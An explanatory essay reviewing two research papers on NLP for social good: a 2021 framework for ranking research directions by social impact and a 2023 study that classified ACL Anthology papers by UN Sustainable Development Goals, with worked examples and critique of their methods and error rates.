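# Rada Mihalcea and Zhijing Jin on measuring the social impact of NLP research

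## The question the two papers ask and what they count as social good

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. Machine translation, search engines, voice assistants and chatbots draw on it. For a long time most of its researchers worked on technical questions about language, such as how to parse a sentence, and few people outside the field encountered the results. Once voice assistants and translation tools had reached millions of homes, some researchers began to ask what the field should work on. One group of them uses the label "NLP for Social Good" (NLP4SG) for NLP work that addresses a social problem, such as software that helps doctors search patient records or software that flags false news stories.

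Two papers by this group try to make the idea more rigorous. *How Good Is NLP?* (Jin, Chauhan and colleagues, 2021) offers researchers a way to judge and rank research directions before they commit to one. In *Beyond Good Intentions*, Gonzalez, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained models to pick the social-good papers out of an archive of 76,000 and sort them by the United Nations' development goals. For both projects, the authors first had to decide what counts as social good, and they did so somewhat differently each time.

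### The authors

The two papers share three authors: Rada Mihalcea, Zhijing Jin and Mrinmaya Sachan of ETH Zürich. Mihalcea is a professor of computer science at the University of Michigan and directs its artificial intelligence laboratory. In *Rada Mihalcea elected to American Academy of Arts and Sciences* (2026), the university says her research ranges from language models to computational social science, with an emphasis on fairness and responsible use.

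Jin was a doctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and ETH Zürich when the papers appeared. She is now an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, according to the university's profile *Zhijing Jin*, and also a research scientist at Max Planck. She co-chairs the ethics committee of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main learned society. She and Mihalcea have continued to work on the subject, and both contributed to *NLP for Social Good*, a 2026 survey with many authors.

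The 2021 paper's other authors were Geeticka Chauhan, then a doctoral student at MIT, and Brian Tse of Oxford. The 2023 paper grew out of Fernando Gonzalez's master's thesis at ETH Zürich under Sachan. Its remaining authors were Bernhard Schölkopf of Max Planck, who was Jin's main doctoral supervisor, and Tom Hope of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the Allen Institute for AI. According to a note on contributions at the end of the paper, the idea and mission came mainly from Jin and Mihalcea. Gonzalez ran the models, built the accompanying website, and shared the dataset work equally with Jin.

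The 2023 paper's first author appears under two surnames. The name is Fernando Gonzalez on the preprint server arXiv and Fernando Adauto in the official record, so the paper is also cited as Adauto, Jin and colleagues (2023), as in *Good Intentions Beyond ACL* by LeFevre, Zeng and colleagues (2025). The full surname seems to be Gonzalez Adauto, the form used in a list of Jin's publications on the page *Zhijing Jin* from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

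### A question about what to work on

Jin and her co-authors state their 2021 question formally. Given a researcher or team with skills *s* who can work on a set *T* of NLP technologies, which technology *t* in *T* would have the best social impact *I*?

The answer depends on who is asking, because a group with ten years' experience of speech recognition and a group with a hospital as its partner have different sets *T*, and the best choice for one may be a poor choice for the other. The question is also comparative, so a project that does some good is still the wrong one, on this view, if the same people could have done much more good with another. In *3Q*, an interview that MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, published about the paper, Chauhan and Jin gave the example of a team that knows how to build translation systems and can build one for film subtitles or one that helps immigrants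 settle in a new country.

Jin and colleagues thought that researchers who wanted to do good had only "intuition and word of mouth recommendations" to go on. By 2021, researchers had published guidelines for running AI projects with a social purpose and had opened a debate about ethics in NLP. Conferences had also begun to ask authors about the wider effects of their work. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, required a statement on broader impact with every paper in 2020, and ACL introduced an optional one in 2021. But Jin and colleagues thought none of this gave researchers a way to compare two possible projects.

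It is plausible that such a tool is missing, but the authors cite no study of how NLP researchers actually pick their topics. Their indirect evidence is that leading conferences publish very little on poverty, hunger, education or climate change, but this could have other causes. Jin named two in *With language models on the rise*, a University of Michigan article about the 2023 project. She said that funding goes elsewhere and that some of these problems never come to the attention of people "in the ivory tower". A researcher without a grant for work on hunger will probably not work on it, even with a perfect method for ranking projects.

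The aim also differs from that of AI ethics. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study what goes wrong, such as bias, unfairness and decisions that nobody can explain. Jin and colleagues give the examples of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced toxic language on Twitter, and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had picked up gender and racial bias. But a system can avoid all these harms without benefiting anyone. Jin and colleagues treat ethical principles as a precondition and look for a benefit as well.

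Jin and colleagues count fixing problems that NLP has caused as a form of social good, along with helping to solve problems that exist outside the field. Work on biased language models therefore belongs to both AI ethics and social good, and any count of social-good papers will depend on how much of this work it includes.

### Three ways to judge an act

Jin and colleagues begin their account of social good with a warning that it depends on context. Saving energy looks like a plain good until somebody falls ill because they left the air conditioning off. For some acts, they think, intuition is enough, and nearly everyone would agree that ending world hunger is good. For contested acts they turn to three schools of normative ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what makes acts right or wrong:

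- Deontology judges an act by duties and rules. Did the person keep a promise, or violate someone's rights?
- Consequentialism judges an act by its results. Are people better or worse off?
- Virtue ethics judges an act by the character behind it. Would an honest, kind or just person do this?

They also cite a survey, published by David Bourget and David Chalmers in 2014, in which 25.9% of professional philosophers backed deontology, 23.6% consequentialism and 18.2% virtue ethics. No school came near a majority, and close to a third of the philosophers endorsed none of the three. That seems a fair reason not to build on one school alone.

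The procedure is to judge the act from each perspective separately, estimate roughly how good it looks from each, and then merge the three estimates into one. Jin and colleagues compare this to the charts businesses use to rate job candidates along several dimensions. They hope that three partial judgements will be less prone to bias than a single overall impression. For the part about duties, they can use the many lists of AI principles that governments, companies and universities have already written. They draw on a survey of principles from 27 such bodies, in which the main themes include privacy, fairness, safety, accountability and transparency.

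Their easy case is the use of NLP in healthcare to save lives. It scores well from all three perspectives, so it is a social good overall. They don't explain why, but the reasons are easy to supply. Doctors have a duty to care for the sick, and a program that finds an overlooked symptom in a patient's notes helps them do so. Patients survive who would otherwise have died. Building such a program is also something a compassionate person would do. Since all three scores are good, it hardly matters how they are combined. But this agreement can easily break down. If the developers trained the program on patient records without the patients' consent, the score for duty would fall even though just as many people would survive.

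The hard case is the trolley problem, which they take from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway tram is about to kill five people, and someone can save them only by an act that kills one other person. Sacrificing that person scores high on consequences, since four more people live, but low on duty and character, since it means killing somebody.

For conflicts like this, Jin and colleagues borrow two rules from work on moral uncertainty, which is about how to act when one does not know which moral theory is right. Under these rules, they favour acts on which the three judgements are more balanced and reject any act that is completely unacceptable from even one perspective.

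The authors do not say what the rules imply for the tram, and the answer is less clear than it looks. It depends largely on whether a low score for duty means "bad" or "completely unacceptable". Someone who believes that killing an innocent person is never permissible will apply the veto and reject the sacrifice. Someone who considers it a grave wrong but not an absolute one has to compare it with standing by, which is also unbalanced because it breaks no rule against killing but leaves five people dead. A strict consequentialist might call standing by completely unacceptable. In that case the veto rules out both options, even though the person beside the track has to take one of them.

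The weighing problem also comes up in ordinary NLP projects. Suppose a team scores two projects from 0 to 10 on duty, consequences and character. Project A gets 2, 9 and 2, and Project B gets 4, 4 and 4. A simple average ranks A higher, by 4.3 to 4, but the rule about balance ranks B higher. Jin and colleagues do not say how large a gain in consequences would make up for a given loss of balance, or whether the three perspectives should count equally. They also do not say who does the scoring, or whether a 4 for character means the same amount of good as a 4 for consequences.

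The gap matters because the authors later treat social impact as a single quantity in their formulas, and three judgements plus a veto do not produce one. They say openly that the paper offers aids to thinking rather than a precise answer, that their three schools come from the analytic tradition in philosophy, and that others may prefer to start elsewhere. The exercise probably helps a team notice an objection it had missed, but it will not help much in choosing between two decent projects.

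### The UN goals as a working definition

Labelling thousands of papers requires a definition of social good that different people can apply in the same way. Jin told the University of Michigan that the team had asked itself how to define social good and how NLP aligns with it. To answer this, they chose the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which the 2021 paper had already used as a list of priorities.

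The SDGs are 17 goals that all UN member states adopted in 2015 and agreed to reach by 2030. Goal 1 is to end poverty and Goal 2 is to end hunger. Goal 3 concerns health, Goal 4 education, Goal 13 the climate, and Goal 16 peace, justice and strong institutions. UNRIC, a UN information centre, explains in *SDGs* that the goals are broken down into 169 more specific targets. In July 2026 the UN reported in *With fewer than five years to 2030* that, of the 139 targets for which it has trend data, 36% were on track or making moderate progress, 49% were moving too slowly, and 15% had fallen below their 2015 levels.

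Because every government has signed the list of goals, researchers who use it cannot be accused of picking their favourite causes. But it is only a list of topics, so it does not replace the moral test of 2021. A program that searches welfare claims for fraud has to do with poverty whether it catches criminals or wrongly cuts families off. The goals also do not directly cover online abuse or false news, which Gonzalez and colleagues had to fit under Goal 16.

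The goals are not numbered in order of importance. The United Nations writes in *Sustainable Development Goals* that fighting poverty must go "hand-in-hand" with improving health and education. Jin and colleagues nevertheless call education the fourth most important area of the SDGs, apparently because it is Goal 4. Gonzalez and colleagues accept that social good has no fixed definition and expect its meaning to change as society's ethical standards change.

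### The archive and the two kinds of error

Gonzalez and colleagues sorted papers from the ACL Anthology, the public archive for the conferences and journals of the ACL and related venues. They collected 76,229 papers published up to 27 May 2022. The archive has since grown to almost 140,000 papers. It is the natural place to look for NLP research, but it omits language papers from general machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, and work that companies build into their products and never publish.

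Reading 76,000 papers by hand is impractical, so a count on that scale relies on a classifier, a program that here labels each paper as social good or not. Researchers describe a classifier's mistakes with two figures: precision, the share of papers labeled social good that actually are, and recall, the share of all the social good papers that the classifier finds.

Suppose an archive holds 100 papers, and 10 of them address a social problem. The classifier flags 8 papers, 6 of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Accuracy would be a poor measure because a program that flagged nothing would be right about 90 of the 100 papers.

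The two kinds of error pull a count in opposite directions. False alarms push it up and missed papers push it down:

number flagged = true number × recall ÷ precision

In the example, 10 × 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 8, so the classifier puts the social-good share at 8% when the true share is 10%. The estimated share is correct whenever precision and recall are equal, even if both are low. The best classifier that Gonzalez and colleagues trained had a precision of 78% and a recall of 74% on its test papers. Those figures are close enough for the estimated share to be roughly right on similar papers, although about one in five of the papers it flags are not social-good papers, and it misses about one in four of those that are.

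## Judging a research direction before starting it

Jin and colleagues' 2021 procedure is for teams that have not started their research, whereas a classifier can sort only existing papers. The team places each technology on a scale from theory to product, estimates the good and harm it would do, and compares the result with its other options. A short checklist at the end is for researchers who want a quicker answer.

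### Four stages from theory to product

Most research reaches the public indirectly, if at all, and it is hard to say what a theory of grammar has done for hospital patients. Jin and colleagues therefore divide the route into four stages:

1. Fundamental theories, such as Noam Chomsky's theories of language.
2. Building blocks, which other researchers use to make tools. One example is information extraction, which pulls facts such as names and dates out of text.
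3. Applicable tools, which do a recognisable job but are not yet products. Systems for machine translation and question answering belong here.
4. Deployed products, such as Google Translate and Amazon Echo, which wrap a tool in a user interface, customer service and a business model.

Each piece of work has its own stage, so work on the same topic can be at different stages. For example, a new method for generating conversational replies is at Stage 3, and a voice assistant that uses it is at Stage 4.

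### Adding up good and harm

For a deployed product *t*, Jin and colleagues add up its effects over all the areas of life in which people use it (their Equation 1):

I(t) = sum over areas of (scale of use in the area × impact in the area)

As one measure of impact they suggest productivity, since much of what NLP does is save time. A doctor who gets through a patient's history faster has more time for the patient. But a propagandist saves time too, so the team first has to decide, with the three moral perspectives, whether the effect in each area is good or bad. Suppose that a translation app helps 1,000 patients talk to their doctors, at 3 points of good each, and helps the police read the private messages of 200 dissidents, at 5 points of harm each. Its impact is 3,000 − 1,000 = 2,000 points. (All the numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.)

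Work at Stages 1 to 3 has no users of its own, so its impact has to come from the products that people later build on it. Jin and colleagues picture technologies as a family tree in which each one has parents that led to it and children that it led to. The impact of an early technology *t* is a sum over its deployed descendants *x* (Equation 2):

I(t) = sum over x of p(x) × cₓ(t) × I(x)

Here p(x) is the chance that somebody succeeds in developing *x*, cₓ(t) is the contribution of *t* to *x*, and I(x) is the impact of *x*, given by Equation 1.

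A new method for summarising text could lead to both a clinical tool that condenses patient records and a propaganda tool that turns news reports into slanted digests.

| Descendant | Chance of success | Contribution | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical tool | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 |
| Propaganda tool | 0.8 | 0.1 | −60 | −4.8 |
| Total | | | | 5.2 |

The method looks worth developing, but if its contribution to the propaganda tool is 0.25 instead of 0.1, the second product becomes −12 and the total falls to −2. The total reaches zero at a contribution of about 0.21, so the team would have to distinguish 0.20 from 0.22 to know whether its method does good or harm. Nobody can estimate a contribution that precisely, and a real summarisation method would have many more than two descendants, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

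The meaning of "contribution" is also unclear. Jin and colleagues say that the formula can be read as the difference P(X | do(t)) − P(X), which is how much more likely the product *x* becomes if someone brings *t* about. In the example, the method would raise the probability of the clinical tool by 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percentage points. A share of the credit is a different quantity. If a rival laboratory was about to publish the same method, the team might still deserve a fifth of the credit for the tool, but its work would have made the tool hardly any more likely. The paper does not separate the two, and the change in likelihood is the better guide for a team choosing what to work on.

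Jin and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the terms used to set priorities "not directly calculable", leave the application of both equations to future work and advise against using the framework where the stakes are high. The framework still has some value as an aid to thinking, because a team that writes "propaganda tool" in its table, with a guess of 0.1 beside it, has identified a guess that needs scrutiny.

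Some data now link NLP papers to their later uses. In *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers*, Zhang (2025) matched 21,104 papers from three leading NLP conferences to records of who had cited them. The papers had 20,218 citations in US patents, 18,586 in news and social media, and 1,223 in policy documents. Language modelling was the only topic with above-average citations per paper in every category, including citations by other researchers. Papers on ethics and bias had the highest citation rate in policy documents and the lowest in patents. Linguistic topics such as word structure and discourse were below average in every category.

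Such counts provide only a little of the information Equation 2 needs. A patent may never lead to a product, a citation does not show how much the cited paper contributed, and a patent for a propaganda tool counts as much as one for a clinical tool. The low figures for linguistics may also be misleading. Papers on parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, did well in patents, and parsing draws on linguistic theory. An inventor who cites the parser does not need to cite the theory behind it, so a count of direct citations misses the long chains that the equation is meant to capture.

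### Whether early research leans positive

Since the sums are impractical to calculate, Jin and colleagues offer some rules of thumb. Developers of Stage 4 products should be the most careful. They should list the uses, estimate the scale of each, and abandon or restrict a product whose overall impact is very negative. Stage 3 researchers should add up the impacts of their work's descendants if they can list them. For Stages 1 and 2, and for Stage 3 work with too many descendants to list, the paper says the overall impact tends to "lean towards positive", because such work creates knowledge that benefits later technology.

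The reason does not support the rule. Knowledge helps anyone who builds on it, and in the example above the same method helped both the hospital and the propagandist. More knowledge may well make the effects larger, but whether they are good depends on what people build.

The best evidence on this comes from a neighbouring field, computer vision. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, along with more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any word from a list of surveillance terms. Of the 1990s papers cited in any patent, 50% were cited in a surveillance patent. For papers from the 2010s, the figure was 79%. The number of papers cited only in other kinds of patent stayed fairly stable, while the number cited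 in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold.

This result counts against a general presumption in favour of early work. Many of these papers are about methods and tools, which the rules of thumb would largely allow, and the researchers could often have foreseen the use. When Kalluri and colleagues read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely, they found that 90% of the documents described technology for extracting data about people, and only 1% dealt solely with things other than people. The result does not show that computer vision has done more harm than good. The percentages leave out papers that no patent has cited, and a single word is enough for a patent to count, so a patent for a camera that notices when an elderly person falls might be included. NLP may also look different, because computer vision has roots in military intelligence.

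Their study also undermines the 2021 paper's suggestion that the introductions of papers and grant proposals already serve as rough estimates of impact. Kalluri and colleagues found that authors often use language that hides surveillance, so a reader who relied on introductions alone would miss much of the harm. Co-author Abeba Birhane gave an example in Trinity College Dublin's announcement of the study's publication in *Nature*, saying that the word "object" often means a person.

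### Comparing projects

To compare projects, Jin and colleagues borrow a test from global priorities research, which studies where money and effort would do the most good. They cite the philosopher William MacAskill for the test, which gives priority to problems that are important, neglected and tractable. Roughly, a problem is important if solving it would help many people a lot, neglected if few others are working on it, and tractable if extra work would make a real difference.

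They illustrate neglect with figures for annual spending, mostly from the 2010s: $1.3 trillion on luxury goods, over $250 billion on global poverty and about $1 billion on preventing pandemics. They have no such figures for the subfields of NLP, which a research team would need. Health is well funded, for example, but there may be hardly anyone working on software for midwives who speak a minority language.

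The paper expresses the test as a formula in which the expected impact of a group *r*'s work on *t* is p(t; r) × I(t), the chance that this group succeeds times the impact of success. If the team with the summarisation method has a one in four chance of making it work, the expected impact is 0.25 × 5.2 = 1.3.

Progress is usually gradual, though, and others may already have done most of the work. Equation 3 therefore measures the marginal impact, which is the difference that one more unit of the group's time or money would make:

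ΔI(t; r) = I(progress so far + the group's addition) − I(progress so far)

Equation 4 picks out the best available technology, t\*, as the one with the largest marginal impact for this group. Equation 5 gives the opportunity cost of working on anything else:

Cost(t; r) = ΔI(t\*; r) − ΔI(t; r)

Suppose a team has a year to spend and three options, and that benefits grow in step with progress.

| Project | Value when complete | Progress now | After the team's year | Marginal impact | Opportunity cost |
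|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking news stories | 1,000 | 90% | 90.2% | 2 | 8 |
| Advice for farmers in a local language | 200 | 5% | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| Help with welfare forms | 100 | 20% | 26% | 6 | 4 |

News checking is by far the most important project here, but the field is so crowded that one more team would make little difference. Advice for farmers is the best choice, even though it is worth only a fifth as much when complete. But if nobody on the team speaks the farmers' language, a year's work might take that project only from 5% to 6% complete, for a gain of 2, and help with welfare forms would then be best. Every formula includes the group *r* because the best choice depends on who does the work.

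The example depends heavily on the assumption that benefits grow in proportion to progress. An advice system that is wrong half the time may be useless or even harmful, and the last tenth of the work may bring nearly all the benefit. In that case, the crowded field could be the right one to join.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Jin and colleagues also argue from expected impact that researchers should put considerable effort into a technology that could do an extremely large amount of good, even when the chance of success is very small. Their example is preventing human extinction, whose impact they describe as "near positive infinity".

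A modest version of this argument is sensible. A 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives saves 100 lives on average, which is better than saving 50 for certain. But the argument breaks down as the benefit approaches infinity, because any chance above zero multiplied by an infinite benefit gives an infinite expected impact. A project with a one in ten chance of preventing extinction then scores no better than one with a one in a trillion chance, so tractability no longer affects the score, and both projects beat every project on hunger or disease. If the same project also has some tiny chance of causing extinction, its expected impact is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

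Using a very large finite number avoids the undefined sums, but the main difficulty remains. The ranking then depends on whether a project's chance of preventing disaster is, say, two or three in a billion, and on whether its chance of causing one is smaller still. No NLP team has evidence that could settle this. Philosophers call the willingness to let such tiny probabilities decide what to do "fanaticism", and some defend it, but the paper gives no argument for it.

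Measuring in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), as Jin and colleagues suggest, also gives a smaller figure. One QALY is a year of life in full health. If eight billion people each have about 40 healthy years left, they would lose roughly 320 billion QALYs in an extinction. A one in a trillion chance of preventing that is worth about a third of a QALY, or four months of one person's healthy life. The value gets near infinity only if one also counts the people who might be born in the distant future. Whether to count them is a contested moral question that the three perspectives do not settle.

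### Seven priorities and the order of the UN goals

The paper uses the UN Sustainable Development Goals to decide which problems are important. It lists seven priorities, with examples of NLP work that existed in 2021 and the authors' own ideas.

| Priority | Existing NLP work | Proposed by Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | Predicting poverty from Wikipedia articles about places | Parsing the profiles of people who apply for funds |
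| Hunger | NLP for agriculture | NLP for food allocation |
| Health and well-being | Analysing clinical notes; psychotherapy and counselling; research on happiness | Assistive speech generation |
| Education | Educational question answering; better textbooks; automated grading; plagiarism detection | Tools for learners with disabilities |
| Equality | Interpretability; ethics of NLP; languages with little training data; NLP for cheap devices | Tools that signal bias in human language and speech |
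| Clean water | None listed | Raising public awareness of water sanitation |
| Clean energy | Models that use less energy; analysing cultural values about climate change | Cross-cultural models of how people see climate change |

A team looking for a project could start with these proposals, but each is only a few words long, and the paper does not apply its own equations to any of them. Some look weak on tractability. For example, people without clean water mostly need pipes and wells, and it is unclear how much an awareness campaign would add.

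The seven priorities closely follow Goals 1 to 7, in order, which fits the paper's ranking of education as the fourth most important area. But *Transforming our world*, the 2015 United Nations agreement that contains the goals, does not support treating their numbers as ranks. It repeatedly calls the goals "integrated and indivisible". It does call ending poverty the greatest global challenge, and it promises to end hunger "as a matter of priority", so one could make a case for the first two places on the list, but not for the rest. Where the agreement describes its plans in more detail, education comes before health, which reverses the numbering.

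*Cherry-picking the Sustainable Development Goals* (2020), a study of reports by 19 national governments, likewise describes the goals as ones that UN members agreed were equally important, but adds that the same governments seem to favour some over others in practice. They have a reason to be selective because, as *The SDGs in Order* from the US think tank New America complains, the world has agreed on too many priorities. Researchers with limited time also have to choose, but they need a reason other than a goal's number.

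The mistake affects more than the sentence about education, because a list that stops at Goal 7 also leaves out Goal 13 on climate and Goal 16 on peace and justice. Climate research appears in the table only under clean energy. Jin and Mihalcea's later survey with many co-authors, *NLP for Social Good*, gives peacebuilding its own section under Goal 16, covering work on predicting conflicts and detecting human rights violations. It also connects environmental research to goals as late in the list as 14 and 15.

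### The checklist and three cases

Jin and colleagues condense their advice into five questions, meant above all for work at Stages 3 and 4:

1. Which people or processes would benefit?
2. Would it reinforce the traditional pattern of who benefits, or would it help underprivileged groups?
3. Would it contribute to priority goals such as poverty, hunger, health, education, equality, clean water and clean energy?
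4. Could it directly improve people's lives, and by how many QALYs?
5. Does it (a) mitigate a problem that NLP has caused or (b) help with a problem outside NLP?

Mihalcea and Jin apply the questions to six areas of research. Translation and other work on low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training models, does best. Speakers of languages such as Filipino gain access to technology that mainly serves English speakers, and immigrants can manage better in a new country. The work, which falls under (b), contributes directly to equality and education, although people who can afford devices will gain more.

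Interpretability research tries to explain how a model reaches its decisions, and Jin and colleagues assess it together with work on fairness and bias. The beneficiaries are people whose loan, job application, court case or medical treatment depends on a model. They think this research can reduce unfairness that AI has introduced, but that with the technology of 2021 it would not make decisions fairer than those people make without AI. It therefore falls under (a). The distinction is useful because a team could work on interpretability for years and only restore the level of fairness that existed before anyone used a model.

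NLP for social media gets the least favorable answers. It benefits social scientists and companies that study markets, and it may indirectly help governments base policy on evidence. It does little to reduce poverty or hunger, since the poorest people have no devices to post from. It could also harm privacy and enable manipulation. Jin and colleagues nevertheless classify it as social good of type (b).

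All six areas are classified as social good of one type or the other. The fifth question has no answer for work that does neither, or that does more harm than good. The fourth mentions QALYs, but none of the case studies gives a figure for them. The checklist also omits much of what the equations were for, with no question about the chance of success, how many others are already doing the work, or what the team could do instead. It doesn't help a team choose between two projects that both "count".

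The most serious omission is a question about who might be harmed. The case study on translation does not mention that a system for a minority language would also let a hostile government read that minority's messages. NLP researchers do see such risks. In the survey for *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of how people might misuse NLP, a majority of the participating professionals considered the field vulnerable. They also had to name harmful uses for particular NLP tasks, and the study includes a separate checklist on misuse. A team could easily add the naming exercise to the 2021 questions, and it would supply the negative terms that Equations 1 and 2 require.

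## Counting social-good papers and matching them to the UN goals

If NLP researchers chose their topics as the 2021 framework recommends, a fair number of papers should be about poverty, hunger and education. Jin and colleagues checked this by hand for one conference. Two years later, Gonzalez and colleagues trained models to check the whole ACL Anthology.

### The 2021 hand count

Jin and colleagues studied the 570 long papers from ACL 2020, the ACL's main annual conference. An NLP researcher with four years' experience assigned each paper to one of the four stages from theory to product and decided whether it had a clear social-good impact. The researcher judged that 89 papers (15.6%) did, and gave each of these a topic from a fixed list.

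Interpretability was the most common topic, followed by misinformation and healthcare. Jin and colleagues thought there were too few papers on education and too little attention to hunger, extreme poverty, clean water and clean energy. They also compared countries and found, for example, that the United States had the most papers on interpretability and none on education, while India had none on misinformation. With only 89 papers spread over a dozen or so topics and at least ten countries, gaps like these may well be due to chance.

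A single annotator labelled the papers to keep the labels consistent, but this means nobody can tell how much the total depends on one person's judgement. "Clear social good impact" is a loose test, and a stricter annotator might have rejected much of the interpretability work, which was the largest group.

### Rules for labelling 5,000 papers

Gonzalez and colleagues began with a sample of 5,000 papers from the archive, which two NLP researchers labelled. The annotators followed a flowchart with two main questions:

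1. Does the paper concern a social-good topic? This means one of the 17 UN goals or a social problem of the digital era, such as online toxicity.
2. Does it address the problem directly? Only tools and products (Stages 3 and 4) qualify.

The guidelines also gave examples of what to include and exclude.

| Subject of the paper | Counted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare and psychological counselling | Yes | Goal 3 (health) |
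| Job matching and training in job skills | Yes | Goal 8 (economy) |
| Making scientific research more efficient | Yes | Goal 9 (innovation) |
| Toxicity, misinformation, privacy, deception | Yes | Goal 16 (peace) |
| General translation, summarisation or sentiment analysis | No | No particular social problem |
| Email sorting, notes of meetings | No | Equally useful for good and bad purposes |
| Grammatical tagging of parliamentary speeches | No | Social data but a neutral task |
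| Translation for low-resource languages | No | Too indirect a link to the goals |
| Finance, simulated battlefield tools | No | Disputed or unknown effects |

The authors call these criteria relatively inclusive. Their examples of qualifying papers include one on language training for hotel receptionists, under Goal 8.

By these rules, 592 of the 5,000 papers (11.8%) counted as social good. Health, peace and education accounted for 82.27% of them, and none addressed poverty or hunger. More than half of the papers under Goal 16, the peace goal, were about toxicity, misinformation, privacy or deception.

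The two annotators mostly agreed about the goals. They chose the same set of goals for 85.35% of papers, and their average Cohen's kappa was 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.95 for education and 0.92 for health, but only 0.69 for inequalities and 0.33 for sustainable cities. A few disagreements can lower kappa sharply when a category is rare, as sustainable cities is, but the annotators do seem to have had different ideas of what belongs in it.

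### The classifier and its mistakes

Gonzalez and colleagues labeled the rest of the archive with SciBERT, a 2019 language model trained on scientific papers. They gave it each paper's title and abstract and retrained only its last layers, which took about an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

Since only about one paper in eight was a positive example, they added training papers that nobody had read. They labeled a paper positive if its title contained a keyword from a list, or if its text was among the 1% most similar to the UN's descriptions of the goals. They labeled papers in the less similar half negative. This method, called distant supervision, takes little effort, but the labels are often wrong.

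The annotators had found 251 social-good papers among the 2,000 kept for testing. The classifier found 185 of these, missed 66, and wrongly added 51 others. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 75.98%. A version without distant supervision scored slightly lower, at 73.42%, but it flagged only 192 papers, about a quarter fewer than the annotators had found. The final classifier flagged 236.

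The classifier labeled 236 of the test papers as social-good papers, close to the correct total of 251, but it got 117 individual labels wrong. Across the whole archive, it flagged 13.07% of 76,229 papers, or about 9,960. If its error rates were the same there, it wrongly flagged about 2,150 of those papers and missed about 2,800 social-good papers. The corrected share would then be 13.9%.

The hand-labelled sample gives a lower figure, 11.8%. If the 5,000 papers are a random sample, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way, so even the uncorrected 13.07% is a little high. Either the classifier produces more false positives in the wider archive than in the test, or the sample is not quite representative. A true share between 11% and 14% seems reasonable. Gonzalez has put the 5,000 papers and the classifier on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data, so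 anyone can check the labels.

### Assigning the UN goals

For the second step, Gonzalez and colleagues gave the title and abstract of each social-good paper to InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model from 2022. They asked which UN goals the paper directly contributed to and allowed more than one answer. They included no examples and no description of the goals, because the model's training had already covered the goals.

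The model's average F1 score, weighted by how common each goal was, was 69.37%. The model did well on health, gender equality and climate. Working back from the published precision and recall to the number of papers shows that it was far off for some other goals.

| Goal | Annotators' count | InstructGPT's count | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy (8) | 58 | 23 | 22 |
| Innovation (9) | 97 | 24 | 16 |
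| Inequalities (10) | 32 | 41 | 10 |
| Sustainable cities (11) | 16 | 51 | 15 |
| Peace (16) | 197 | 182 | 153 |

The model's errors on cities and innovation do not cancel out. A chart of its labels would show twice as many papers on cities as on innovation, whereas the annotators found six times as many on innovation as on cities. For inequalities, the total is not far off, but three-quarters of the papers the model counted do not belong there. Gonzalez and colleagues suspect that the word "bias" causes some of these errors, since in NLP papers it can mean either prejudice against a group of people or a statistical quirk in the data.

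The authors also added papers on rare goals to the test data, because the original sample had too few. They ran keyword searches for each rare goal on the papers the classifier had flagged, read the 261 candidates, and kept 167, more than a fifth of the 759 papers labelled by goal. Adding these papers makes precision look better than it would be in the archive, where there are fewer correct papers to find and just as many chances for false alarms. The search supplied 11 papers on sustainable cities, probably most of the 16 in the table, so in the archive the model may overcount that goal by much more than a factor of three.

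The keyword search is also the best evidence about poverty. The sample of 592 papers contained none on poverty, but the whole archive could still contain up to about 50. The search covered nearly 10,000 flagged papers and found only one candidate for poverty, which the annotators rejected. It found 25 candidates for hunger, and the annotators kept four. The search would have missed papers that the classifier overlooked or that used other words, but work on either goal is clearly very rare.

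These scores come from 2022 models. Cadeddu, Chessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models*, reached an F1 of 92.4% at assigning UN goals with a retrained version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Their task was easier, though, because each text had only one goal, every goal had the same number of texts, and they had dropped the texts on which volunteers disagreed substantially. Researchers who count papers this way now use newer models, such as GPT-4o in the study by LeFevre and colleagues and DeepSeek-V3 in *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026). A better model would probably avoid many of InstructGPT's mistakes, but it wouldn't resolve disagreements between trained readers about what counts as a paper on sustainable cities.

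Gonzalez and colleagues also asked InstructGPT to explain its choices, and they read 200 of its explanations for correct answers. They judged that 77.6% gave a convincing chain from the research to the benefit. One unconvincing explanation went straight from more accurate coding of medical records to better care for patients, without saying how the first leads to the second. Researchers who follow the 2021 framework spell out these intermediate steps.

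### Tasks and methods

In the last step, the authors had InstructGPT name each paper's NLP task and methods. Its answers matched the annotators' wording exactly for 19.12% of tasks and 11.55% of methods. On BERTScore, which gives credit for similar meaning, it scored 84.65% for tasks and 77.95% for methods. These scores can't be read as the share of correct answers, because even BERT, an older and weaker model, scored 82.29% on tasks. The authors then grouped different names for the same thing, partly by hand.

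Gonzalez and colleagues call the three-step system PaperAnalyzer. On its website, they showed the results in a diagram linking goals to tasks and tasks to methods, and readers could click on any of them for a list of papers. These lists may be the most practical use of the system, because someone new to health research can skip the one paper in five that doesn't belong. Readers who quote the chart's percentages can't see those mistakes.

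### Growth over time and the neglected goals

By the classifier's count, the social-good share rose from 8.2% in 1980 to 19.0% in 2020. The authors warn that the yearly figures are only as accurate as the classifier. The early figures are especially uncertain because the archive has few papers from those years, and the classifier may also recognise recent vocabulary better than that of 1980. But the hand-labelled papers also show a steady rise from 2000, so the growth in recent decades is probably real.

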